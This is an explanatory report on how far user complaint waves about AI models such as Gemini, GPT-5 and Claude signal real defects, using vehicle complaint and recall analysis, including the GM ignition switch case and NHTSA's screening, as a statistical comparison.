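# How informative informal user reports are about AI model behaviour

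## What a user report is and how to measure what it tells us

A user report is a user's unprompted account of something a product did. Users may send it to the maker or a regulator through a complaint form, or post it publicly on a forum or social media. American car owners have sent such reports to the federal government for decades. Since 2023, users of AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have also written many, often to say that a model they relied on has become worse.

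Developers test models with evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. During a complaint wave (a rise in similar reports about one product within days or weeks), the scores may not change. Thousands of people are then reporting a decline that the developer cannot find. An engineer has to decide whether to spend a week looking for a bug, and a customer or a regulator has to decide whom to believe.

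In autumn 2026, after threads on Reddit described Google's assistant Gemini as getting "dumber", the technology site Android Authority polled its readers. Walker (2026) reported in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that over 60% of more than 1,200 voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months, while just under 20% disagreed and 14.6% were unsure. Readers chose whether to vote, so the figure is a poor estimate of what Gemini's users as a whole think. The main question is how often a poll would give a result like this when nothing had changed, and we could not answer it even with a perfect survey of opinion.

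### Three claims in one complaint

A typical complaint combines a symptom, a trend and a cause. The symptom is what the user saw, such as the model forgetting an earlier instruction. The trend is a comparison with the past, such as the model being worse than last month. The cause is an explanation, such as the company having swapped in a cheaper model. One thread on OpenAI's forum, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, contains all three. Users described ignored instructions and repeated text, dated the decline to recent weeks, and wondered whether OpenAI had shortened the model's reasoning to reduce the load on its servers. The user who suggested this called it speculation. In a similar thread about Gemini, *Did You Push a Silent Update?*, one user noticed that some buttons had been rearranged and dated the decline from that change.

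Users observe the symptom directly. Their judgment of the trend depends on memory and on having given the model comparable tasks before. They usually can't observe the cause at all. A user's claims about the symptom, the trend and the cause can each be true or false independently of the others.

For example, a user can describe a real symptom but be wrong about the trend. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". It used 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers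 started out harsher than earlier ones. Yet in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Their standard for an acceptable answer rose, while their judgement of which answer was better stayed about the same. A user whose standards have risen in this way can complain sincerely about a flawed answer and be wrong that the model used to do better. Arena's voters are people who enjoy comparing AI models, and the data end in August 2024, so the study shows that the effect exists but does not measure how much of any later wave of complaints it explains.

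Mistaken causes are easier to document. Around 2010, many Toyota owners reported that their cars had accelerated without warning, and many people suspected the electronic throttle. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA engineers to investigate. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that they found no electronic cause of large throttle openings. Investigators found two mechanical defects, floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal and pedals that stuck, and Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles. But most complaints were about surges from a standstill or a very low speed, and NHTSA judged that these generally had no cause in the vehicle. Where drivers said the brakes had failed, the most likely explanation was that they had pressed the accelerator by mistake.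 So even a user's description of the symptom can mix observation with inference. These drivers were right that the car had surged but probably wrong about which pedal they were pressing.

AI users also misjudge causes. In spring 2026, many suspected that Anthropic had deliberately scaled Claude back to save money or computing power, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic denied any intentional degradation and traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

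### What can change behind one name

That software matters because nobody who uses an AI product uses the model by itself. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A serving system, made up of hardware and software, runs the model and returns its answers. The product layer surrounds both and consists of the instructions, default settings and tools that an application adds. It includes the system prompt, which is text the developer places before whatever the user types.

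The model, the serving system and the product layer can each change while the name on the screen stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways to alter a deployed model, including fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization (storing the weights less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run) and distillation (training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another). A company may also switch the serving system to different chips or code. Faults can occur there too. In August and September 2025, some requests to Claude went to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three product-layer incidents in 2025, in which an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot,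 on the platform X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other.

Vendors promise not to change dated model versions, such as gpt-4-0613, but they may point an undated name at a newer model at any time. Even a dated version fixes only the model, and the company can still run it with a different system prompt or a tighter limit on answer length. This is one way for both sides of a dispute to be right. A developer who tests the model through its API, the interface programmers use, bypasses the application's product layer and may correctly find nothing wrong while people using the application get worse answers.

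A silent change doesn't necessarily make a model worse, either. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly queries for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies make models available to other software. They identified 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Their method detects shifts in the distribution of a model's answers but does not distinguish improvements from declines. One shift probably reflected only a superficial change in how the software turned the model's output into text. A user who suspected a silent update in that case would have been right, but could still have been wrong that the model was "dumbed down".

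We also need to separate capability, which is what a model can do, from behaviour, which is what it does by default. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, and call a system's tendencies propensities. A change in behaviour can easily be mistaken for a loss of capability. In 2023 three researchers reported that GPT-4 had become far worse at recognising prime numbers within three months, but all 500 numbers in their test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". Neither version did the arithmetic, so the default guess had changed but the ability was as poor in March as in June.

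Users learn by trial and error which prompts work for them, and a change in a model's behaviour can break those prompts even if the model could still do the task with different wording. Such a loss can be a defect, which here means a fault in the product or its settings that makes it behave worse than intended or puts people at risk. A defect is confirmed once the maker, a regulator or an independent test has established the cause.

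### Measuring a signal

We can judge how much a wave of complaints should change our opinion using the same few measures we use to judge how far to trust a medical test. In an invented example, a company releases 1,000 updates, 100 of which contain a defect, and waves of complaints follow some of the updates.

| | Complaint wave | No wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No defect | 180 | 720 | 900 |
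| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a real defect in which a wave of reports appears, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without a defect in which a wave appears anyway, here 180 of 900, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate. Here it is 4, which means a wave is four times as likely when there is a defect as when there is none. The predictive value is the share of waves that coincide with a real defect, here 80 of 260, or about 31%.

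People often confuse sensitivity with predictive value. A signal that catches four defects in five sounds dependable, and yet more than two thirds of the waves in the table are false alarms, because sound updates outnumber defective ones nine to one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the dependence explicit. In its odds form it reads:

odds of a defect after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

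A 10% chance of a defect means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, and 4 out of 13 is again 31%. The same wave would have raised the probability to 80% if half of the updates had been defective, but only to about 4% if one in a hundred had been. The absence of a wave is also informative, since 20 of the 740 updates without one were defective, which lowers the probability from 10% to just under 3%.

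The rule can also account for the developer's clean test result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evaluation catches half of all defects and wrongly shows a decline in 5% of sound updates. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53, and lowers the probability of a defect from 31% to 19%, still nearly twice what it was before anyone complained. This calculation assumes that errors in complaints and tests are independent, which will not hold for a fault that both users and tests tend to miss.

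In real cases the false alarm rate is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, since it requires a record of what users say when nothing is wrong. Chen and colleagues come close to such a record with their votes on unchanged models. Of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes to judge, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" verdicts, so treating such a rise as evidence of decline would have produced 17 false alarms. An audit summarised by the National Law Review found a similar gap at the regulator NHTSA, which did not consistently work out what its tests of manufacturers' early-warning data would show if there were no safety defect, and so could not separate random variation from a real deviation. A strict threshold reduces false alarms but misses small changes. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, flagged a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above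 its recent average.

Complaint counts are also hard to interpret because the reporting rate, the share of incidents that anyone reports, is seldom known. If reports double, incidents may have doubled, or the reporting rate may have. News coverage can raise the reporting rate, which is known as a publicity effect. In the Toyota case, NHTSA and NASA both concluded that publicity about investigations, recalls and congressional hearings was the main influence on the timing and number of complaints.

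The last measure is lead time, the time between the first usable signal and official confirmation or a recall. A weak signal that arrives a year before the maker would have found the fault may be much more useful than an accurate one that arrives only a week before.

### Recalls as a standard of truth

To calculate any of these rates, researchers need to know which products were defective. Research on vehicles usually counts a product as defective if it was recalled. A recall is a maker's formal campaign to repair or withdraw a product because it has a safety defect or breaches a standard. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how a complaint can lead to one. An owner files the complaint online or by telephone, and the staff who cover that manufacturer read new complaints every day. Screeners discard complaints unrelated to safety,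 such as those about seat upholstery, group the rest with similar reports, and rate each potential defect by how severely it could injure someone and how often it occurs. No set number of complaints triggers the next step, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. If the evidence seems sufficient, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation, asks the manufacturer for technical documents and its own record of complaints, and aims to finish within eight months. Unresolved cases move to an engineering analysis, which may include laboratory tests and vehicle inspections and which the agency aims to finish within 18 months. NHTSA can then request a recall and, if the company refuses, order one.

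Manufacturers usually act before that point. In 2019 the agency received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 needed further substantive review, and oversaw 966 recalls, but it needed only 88 formal investigations. The ratio of recalls to complaints is not a predictive value, because hundreds of complaints may concern one defect and some recalls begin with a manufacturer's own findings or a failed compliance test.

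Recalls are also an imperfect standard because some real defects never lead to one. The law requires a recall only if a defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash, so a fault that only makes a car unpleasant to own does not qualify. NHTSA also closes investigations when it lacks sufficient evidence, even though the vehicle may still be defective. Anyone who scored complaints against recalls would count complaints in these cases as false alarms. Before the 2014 recall, they would also have counted early complaints about General Motors' faulty ignition switch as false alarms.

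Other recalls happen partly because people complained. NHTSA calls it an "influenced recall" when a manufacturer acts at the agency's urging during or after an investigation, and complaints are among the main reasons the agency investigates. Complaints then appear to predict an outcome they helped cause. Defects that nobody complains about get less scrutiny and may never enter the record, which makes the sensitivity of complaints look better than it is. A recall also doesn't show that every earlier complaint was correct. Toyota's recalls dealt with real defects, but NHTSA concluded that most of the acceleration complaints had described something else.

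With AI models, it is usually the developer who confirms a fault, and the same circularity applies. Anthropic wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that detailed community reports had helped it find two faults in Claude that it fixed in September 2025. Often no confirmation is available. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes to the models they served. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the suspected changes, if any, were defects.

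## The General Motors ignition switch: what complaints showed and why the regulator missed it

On 7 February 2014 General Motors (GM) told NHTSA that it would recall certain Chevrolet Cobalts and Pontiac G5s because of a faulty ignition switch. Owners had been describing the fault to the agency since 2003. Auditors at the US Department of Transportation (DOT), NHTSA's parent department, later went through the agency's files, so the handling of these complaints is unusually well documented. Their report, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), records what the agency received, who read it and what they decided.

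### One fault, two kinds of complaint

The switch turned too easily. A knee against the key ring or a bump in the road could move it from "run" to "accessory" or "off" while the car was moving. The engine then shut off, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash. GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States over the fault, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

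The defect made some owners' cars cut out on the road, and they often knew why because they had felt a knee touch the keys. Other owners had been in crashes where the air bags did not deploy, and they had no way of knowing that the key's position was involved. An owner could therefore report one of these failures accurately without suspecting the other.

The clearest early complaint came in June 2005, when the owner of a 2005 Cobalt sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM. Her car had shut off three times while she was driving. The dealer's service manager had made the switch turn when his knee hit a gadget on her key chain. She dismissed the other causes suggested in a GM bulletin. "The problem is the ignition turn switch is poorly installed," she wrote, and she called it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one". She was right about the symptom and the part, and wrong only in blaming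 the installation, because the switch itself offered too little resistance. GM began the recall more than eight and a half years later.

| Year | What reached NHTSA | What NHTSA did |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | An owner reports that a Saturn Ion cut out three times, twice at 65 miles an hour, when a knee hit the keys | A contractor files the report under headlight switches |
| 2005 | A GM employee and several owners report Cobalts that shut off while moving | Crash investigators start work on a fatal Cobalt crash with the switch in "accessory" |
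| 2007 | A state trooper's report links the switch to air bags that stayed shut | A panel declines to investigate air bag failures in Cobalts and Ions |
| 2010 | More owners complain of air bags that stayed shut | A screener considers reopening the question and drops it |
| 2012–2013 | GM sends 13 field reports on Cobalt air bags that may concern the switch | Staff read one of them before the recall |
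| 2014 | GM announces the first recall in February and extends it twice by the end of March | Staff discuss the switch defect for the first time, by their own account |

Seven years before GM's recall, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash needed only five complaints to connect the ignition switch to the air bags' failure. A 2005 Cobalt had hit trees, and its air bags had not inflated. The trooper searched NHTSA's own website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts switching off on the road, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key. The State Patrol's report, finished in February 2007, concluded that the switch had apparently slipped to "accessory" before the impact and kept the air bags from inflating.

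GM passed the report to NHTSA in June 2007. Two employees reviewed the file, but neither recorded the link. One of them, an air bag investigator, noticed that the car's data recorder showed the power mode as "accessory", but he attributed the failure to the delay between the first and last impacts.

### How the agency lost the signal

Between January 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the vehicles with the faulty ignition switch. That total covers every kind of problem owners reported, and the DOT Office of Inspector General did not count how many concerned the switch. Only 72 mentioned an injury and three a death. The useful reports were a small share of these complaints, which were themselves a small share of all the complaints the agency received, nearly 78,000 in 2014 alone.

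One employee read every complaint first. He read about 330 each working day and spent roughly half the day on other duties, which left about four hours for reading, or 44 seconds per complaint. He passed about 10% to eight specialised screeners, and the auditors found no assurance that anyone looked at the other 90% again. The screeners could search all the complaints for problems in their own area, but half of them said they did not do so consistently.

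Screening let through an even smaller share of complaints than usual for the cars with the bad switch. In 2013 NHTSA began requiring screeners to record their reasons. From then until the recall, it received 926 complaints about these cars, and the first screener passed on 27, or 3%. Eleven of the 27 were reports that the front air bags had failed to inflate. The specialists rejected all eleven, noting "no actionable trend indicated" or "minimal hazard".

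Inaccurate and vague complaints were part of the difficulty. According to the first screener, 50–75% named the wrong part and about 25% were too vague to show whether there was a safety problem. These are one employee's estimates, although nobody at the agency read more complaints. NHTSA's web form offered owners 18 undefined categories of parts and did not accept photographs or police reports.

Professionals classified the fault no better. GM filed one employee's account of it under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another's under "Electrical", and a service bulletin about it under "Steering". It assigned no component to the fatal Wisconsin crash. Anyone counting reports in a single category would have seen only a fraction of them.

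NHTSA drew the wrong conclusion from its complaint counts. In November 2007 the air bag investigator compared the Cobalt and the Ion with similar cars and found that owners complained about uninflated air bags at a similar rate. He updated the analysis in 2010 and found that the rate was falling, so the screener dropped the idea of reopening the question. Air bags are designed not to inflate in some crashes, so every model attracts such complaints. Their number was probably weak evidence of a defect, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The death and injury claims that manufacturers must report pointed more clearly to the Cobalt. In a 2011 comparison of 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, the Cobalt ranked 15th by owners' complaints but fourth by deaths and second by injuries.

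The agency's automated tests did not help either. It ran four statistical tests on the totals that manufacturers reported, without a baseline for what a defect-free vehicle would produce. The staff who interpreted the results had no training in statistics. They said that one test gave different results when they reran it, although its developer told the auditors that the same data should always give the same result. A fifth test, a text filter for manufacturers' field reports, could not read the .docx files that GM began sending in 2012. This was the main reason staff missed most of the 13 reports on Cobalt air bags, and they did not notice the problem until after the recall.

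Even so, an NHTSA screener proposed an investigation of the air bag problem in September 2007, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel turned the proposal down in November and did not record why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and the fact that the cars had left the road. NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had not attended, wrote that the proposal looked like one "we want to jump on". The agency assigned the screener to watch for further cases, but he left in 2008 and his division chief did not reassign the work.

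The panel also had a reason to be selective. One division chief feared that NHTSA would lose credibility with manufacturers if it kept opening investigations that ended without a recall. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. The agency achieved this high predictive value partly by turning away uncertain cases, which lowers sensitivity. In 2013 it declined 32 of 56 proposals on light vehicles, 18 of them without a documented reason. Three screeners said they hesitated to propose anything resembling a case their superiors had already refused.

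In NHTSA's defence, the auditors read these files knowing which complaints would turn out to matter, and they did not examine whether GM had told the agency everything it knew. NHTSA replied that 28 screeners, analysts and investigators were responsible for 265 million vehicles, and that over ten years the office had carried out 1,060 investigations, which resulted in 1,889 recalls. The owner's 2005 letter is easy to pick out in hindsight, but hindsight does not explain why two employees who had the trooper's report missed its main point.

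### What NHTSA changed afterwards

The auditors made 17 recommendations in 2015, and NHTSA accepted all of them. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) told the Senate that NHTSA had completed 12 by November 2016. Owners could now attach documents to a complaint, and when a screener left, a division chief had to pass on the problems the screener had been watching. The statistical reforms stalled because NHTSA had concluded that the manufacturers' data could not support any criterion for telling a significant result from noise. The tests therefore still had no baseline at that point.

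NHTSA staff did not always follow new rules. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed To Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016) examined ten reforms that NHTSA had agreed to in 2011, after the Toyota case, and found that the agency had adequately carried out three. One of the three concerned complaints, and 90 of 99 files now identified the complaints behind each potential defect. But 18 of 43 sampled files contained no record of the preliminary work, and investigators had used a new evidence checklist in only four of 36 preliminary evaluations. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2018) also criticised how NHTSA monitors recalls.

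By 2020 NHTSA had also replaced the single first reader with staff assigned to each manufacturer. NHTSA rates potential defects on a grid of severity and frequency, and severity depends partly on whether the driver would get any warning. A potentially fatal fault that gives no warning is rated at least yellow, the middle rating, however rare it is, and red if it reaches the second-lowest of five frequency levels. Such a grid might have changed the outcome in 2007, when an ordinary complaint rate counted against a proposal that cited four deaths.

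Investigators often did not use the grid as intended, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). Of 182 potential defects under review in September 2021, 74 had no priority score, including some that involved alleged fires and fuel leaks. A red rating did not require an investigation. The auditors selected ten of the highest-ranked cases, and more than eight months later NHTSA was still reviewing five of them.

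Formal investigations were slow too. Of the 27 that began in 2018 and 2019, 26 missed their deadlines. The preliminary evaluations among them had been open for an average of 617 days, while the target was 120. The main divisions grew from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the office still opened only about 17 preliminary evaluations a year. Old weaknesses in record-keeping also remained. In one case, NHTSA held off because it expected a manufacturer to act soon. When it checked four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not recall the conversation.

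The volume of complaints has hardly changed since the GM recall. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* shows 76,304 complaints from April 2025 to March 2026, or about 320 per working day, alongside 1,008 recalls and 38 new investigations. Across the whole agency, staffing fell from the equivalent of 782 full-time employees in 2025 to 590 in 2026, and NHTSA has requested 544 for 2027, according to its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*. When the departures became known, the transportation secretary said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025).

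These staff figures do not show how many people still read complaints, and the defects office has not become less active. It opened 28 investigations between mid-March and the end of November 2025, up from 21 in the same period of 2024, according to *Open for Business* by the law firm Sidley. Complaints remain central to this work. On 13 November 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis that cited 701 of them.

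### A statistical alarm for complaints

A computer can go through every complaint every day, which no screener at NHTSA had time to do. *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry* (Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a statistical alarm would have caught the ignition switch defect. Three of the four authors work at a company called DrivePulse. The study used about two million complaints that NHTSA received between 1995 and October 2025, plus posts from two car-repair forums.

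The authors take one model and one component at a time, such as the Cobalt and its electrical system. Raw counts would mislead them, because a car that sells well collects more complaints about everything. They therefore compare two shares: the component's share of complaints about that model, P, and its share of complaints about all vehicles, P₀. If C is the number of complaints about the component and model in the past year, the indicator is:

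δ = log(C) × D(P, P₀)

D is a standardised difference, or the gap between the two shares divided by a measure of how much such shares vary. The logarithm gives larger counts more weight, so a gap based on two or three complaints gets little, but the weight grows slowly enough that a popular car does not dominate.

The paper actually defines P as the model's share of all complaints about the component, which is not comparable with P₀. This must be a mistake, because in the paper's example a Land Rover Discovery's engine scores worse than a Honda Accord's despite fewer complaints. That can happen only if P is the component's share of all complaints about the model.

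Suppose, with invented numbers, that electrical faults make up 15% of all complaints but 30 of the 100 complaints about one model. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by √(0.15 × 0.85), or about 0.36, gives a D of 0.42. Multiplying D by the natural logarithm of 30, about 3.4, gives a δ of about 1.43.

The next step converts δ into a score between −1 and 1, where 0 is average and higher is worse:

φ = 2 × (Pr(Z ≤ δ) − 0.5)

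Z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve, and in the example φ is about 0.85. The method rescales the score to run from 0 to 1, using ½(φ + 1), which gives 0.92 here. It flags a day when the average rescaled score over the past 180 days exceeds 0.65 with at least 99% confidence. It then merges flagged periods less than a year apart into a single event and discards events that rest on too few complaints. A language model writes a short summary of the complaints behind each event.

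This produced 15,490 events from NHTSA's complaints and 321 from the forums. The GM test was limited to models in GM's eight ignition switch recalls, and to events in the electrical category whose summary contained the word "ignition". That left 37 events on 24 models, none of them from the forums. For 19 of the 24 models (79%), at least one event began before the recall. These 29 early events began an average of 7.43 years before the recall.

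### How much the GM test proves

The 79% covers only the 24 recalled models for which the search found a matching event at some time, so it is not the method's sensitivity. Any recalled model that the method missed completely was left out of the count. If the eight recalls covered 30 models, for instance, the sensitivity would be 19 out of 30, or 63%.

Chance could account for most of the lead time. The authors accepted any event that ended after September 2001 and began before September 2015. Events in the whole database last 798 days on average, so a typical one could begin as early as mid-1999 and still qualify. If events began at random between then and September 2015, about 90% of them would begin before the February 2014 recall, with an average lead time of about 7.3 years. In the actual data, 78% of events (29 of 37) began before the recall, with an average lead time of 7.43 years.

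This check is rough, since some of the cars did not exist in 1999 and GM's events may have been longer or shorter than average. Still, it means that a lead time of seven years is no evidence that the alarm had detected the switch defect. Events became more frequent after the recall, as we would expect from the publicity effect.

Jones and colleagues put more weight on a different match in timing. Of the 29 early events, 18 began between 2001 and 2007, which they describe as "precisely when GM was internally aware of the defect". But they also write that GM's engineers knew of it by 2004–2005. An event on the Pontiac Grand Prix that they call particularly striking began in February 2001, about three years before that, and the earliest event began in late 1997, 16.3 years before the recall. Even a closer match would be weak evidence, because GM introduced the Ion and the Cobalt in these years,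 and complaints of every kind start when people begin to drive a new car.

The filter for "ignition" may also let in irrelevant complaints, because the electrical category includes lights, sensors and ordinary starting trouble, and a summary can mention ignition without describing a switch that slips. The researchers read all 37 summaries and found none that they should definitely exclude, but they acknowledge that some describe broader electrical problems. The method can also miss relevant complaints, because it relies on the same component labels that owners and contractors often got wrong. For example, a count of electrical complaints would have left out the 2003 report that a contractor filed under headlights.

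The paper also gives no false alarm rate, on the grounds that most events have no known outcome to check against. The authors acknowledge that one case cannot show how the method performs in general. The threshold looks easy to cross. In the invented example above, a model with 30 electrical complaints would reach an average of 0.65 if they made up 19% of its complaints instead of the usual 15%. The 99% confidence level may also be less strict than it sounds, because each day's score uses a full year of complaints. Neighbouring days therefore share nearly all their data, and the paper describes no correction for this.

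The number of events supports the same conclusion. The database gains roughly 530 events a year, and if each lasts 798 days on average, about 1,150 would be open at any one time. NHTSA had 182 potential defects under review in September 2021 and was struggling to keep up with them. Half of the events are based on eight complaints or fewer. Many may reflect real faults that are annoying but not dangerous. Owners would want to know about these faults, but they would still take up an investigator's time.

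Researchers could settle much of this by running the same search, over the same years, on similar cars from other manufacturers that never had an ignition switch recall. The GM result would be impressive if 20% of those models had an "ignition" event before 2014, but it would mean very little if 70% did.

Some individual events are more convincing than the averages. One on the Cobalt began in June 2006 and was based on 29 complaints over 12 months. Unlike many of the others, it concerns a model that certainly had the bad switch, and in the year before, several owners had told NHTSA that their Cobalts shut off on the road. The event appeared in the electrical category, whereas NHTSA counted complaints about air bags in its own checks in 2007 and 2010 and found nothing unusual.

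The event began 17 months before the panel met to discuss the air bags, and a screener who had read those 29 complaints might have raised the switch at that meeting. But NHTSA already had the trooper's report on file by then, so the alarm would have helped only if someone had read the complaints behind it and asked what else lost power when the engine stopped.

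## How well complaints and online reviews predict recalls

Owners accurately described the General Motors ignition switch fault years before the recall, but this is a single case, and auditors studied it because the agency had failed. To measure how well complaints predict recalls in general, we need complaint and recall rates across many products, including products that were never recalled.

### How many recalls involve the regulator

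According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), manufacturers made 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025, or 12%, at NHTSA's urging. But these "influenced" recalls covered half of all the vehicles, tyres, child seats and other equipment recalled that year. They covered about 128,000 products each on average, compared with about 18,000 for the other recalls.

| Year | All recalls | Influenced recalls | Influenced share of recalls | Influenced share of recalled products |
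|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 570 | 175 | 31% | 49% |
| 2015 | 970 | 102 | 11% | 72% |
| 2022 | 1,050 | 33 | 3% | 10% |
| 2024 | 1,073 | 47 | 4% | 27% |
| 2025 | 997 | 123 | 12% | 50% |

The last column varies widely because a few very large recalls dominate it. NHTSA also revises which recalls it labels as influenced. Its *2024 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2025) listed 44 influenced recalls for 2024, and the next edition listed 47. The three additions involved violations of safety standards, and they raised the influenced share of recalled products from 21% to 27%.

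Recalls that NHTSA influences can still be voluntary. NHTSA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that manufacturers had carried out every safety defect recall of passenger vehicles since 2000 voluntarily (GAO, *Auto Safety*, 2011).

These figures also don't show how many recalls began with complaints. Of the 123 influenced recalls in 2025, 22 concerned breaches of standards, which the agency can find by testing vehicles itself. But a manufacturer that recalls a car without any pressure may be acting on complaints from its own customers. Researchers disagree about how common that is. Shi, Qu and Liu (2024), in *Screening Consumer Complaints for Recall Management*, write that almost all recalls in industries such as cars and food stem from complaints to the companies. Jones and colleagues write that many recalls happen without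 an earlier rise in complaints, because they come from warranty data, compliance problems or the manufacturer's own findings.

In 2011 and 2012, 70% of NHTSA's investigations ended in a recall. This figure doesn't measure how well a complaint predicts a recall, because NHTSA chooses which complaints to investigate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that complaints form 1,000 clusters, each about one possible fault. NHTSA investigates 20 clusters, and 14 of the investigations end in a recall. Manufacturers announce another 86 recalls unprompted, 36 of them for faults described in the other 980 clusters. Then 70% of investigations end in a recall and 14% of recalls are influenced by an investigation, but a recall follows only 50 of the 1,000 clusters, or 5%. To estimate that last figure, researchers have to track all the clusters, including those NHTSA did not investigate.

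### Predicting recalls from complaint text

Shi and colleagues came close to doing this for the 20 car brands with the highest US sales. They used NHTSA data on complaints and recalls from 2000 to 2019 and treated each model year of a car, such as the 2009 Toyota Camry, as one case. They kept cases with at least three complaints and ignored everything after the first recall. This left 62,353 complaints about 1,693 cases. Manufacturers had recalled 1,280 of those cases (76%).

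Simple statistics barely separated the recalled cars from the rest. Cars without a recall had more complaints on average, 54 versus 31, because they had been collecting complaints for longer. After adjusting for the car's age and type, there was no significant difference in reported crashes, injuries or deaths.

On average, only 11% of the components named in owners' complaints about a recalled car matched the recalled component. Air bags were the most common reason for a recall, but owners more often named the power train, the electrical system or speed control. Drivers notice when an engine stalls, but they have no reason to suspect an air bag that has never had to inflate.

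The researchers therefore worked with what owners had written. They used a topic model, a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. Theirs found 23 topics in the complaints and recall notices, most of them about parts of the car. It describes each complaint by its proportions of these topics, ν, and predicts the proportions in the recall notice, θ, as a weighted average:

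θ ≈ ρ₁ν₁ + ρ₂ν₂ + … + ρₙνₙ

The model averages the complaints using weights ρ that add up to 1. Suppose one complaint is 90% about brakes and another 10%. A simple average gives 50%, but weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 74%. The model learns the weights by comparing old complaints with the recall notices that followed, so nobody has to label which complaints mattered. Complaints that arrived early or mentioned a crash, fire or injury tended to get more weight.

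Owners of cars that were never recalled also wrote more about warranties and road conditions, while owners of recalled cars wrote more about repeated contact with dealers and manufacturers. A car that has been back to the dealer three times probably has a fault that ordinary repairs do not fix.

Shi and colleagues gave XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, the weighted average, the car's characteristics, and basic facts about its complaints, such as their number. They tested it on 338 cases they had kept out of the training data.

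| Information given to the program | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's characteristics and basic facts about complaints | 65% | 28% | 2.4 |
| The same, plus topics with equal weights | 71% | 19% | 3.7 |
| The same, plus topics with learned weights | 74% | 13% | 5.6 |

Reading the complaints thus more than doubled the likelihood ratio. The percentages imply that the full method flagged 199 cases, of which manufacturers had recalled 188, a predictive value of 94%. That figure is high partly because manufacturers had recalled 75% of all the test cases, so flagging every car would have given a predictive value of 75%. An agency's list of suspect products will rarely contain such a high share of defective ones. With the same likelihood ratio, the predictive value would be 38% if one case in ten led to a recall, and 23% if one in twenty did.

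The data exclude recalls with fewer than three prior complaints, so the 74% overstates the share of all recalls that complaints could reveal. Some of the false alarms may have been real defects that led manufacturers to issue recalls after the data ended.

The method was much worse at identifying the faulty component than at detecting that a car had a serious fault. It picked three components for each recalled car, and Shi and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right. It succeeded 27% of the time when it used the ten most important complaints, compared with 21% when it relied on the components that owners had selected.

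The paper also tests how far ahead the program can predict recalls. It uses the AUC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking 100%. The AUC was 86% one month before a recall and 80% a year before, compared with 75% and 71% without the text. These tests used only cars that manufacturers eventually recalled, so they are better evidence of how well the program predicts when a recall will come than whether one will.

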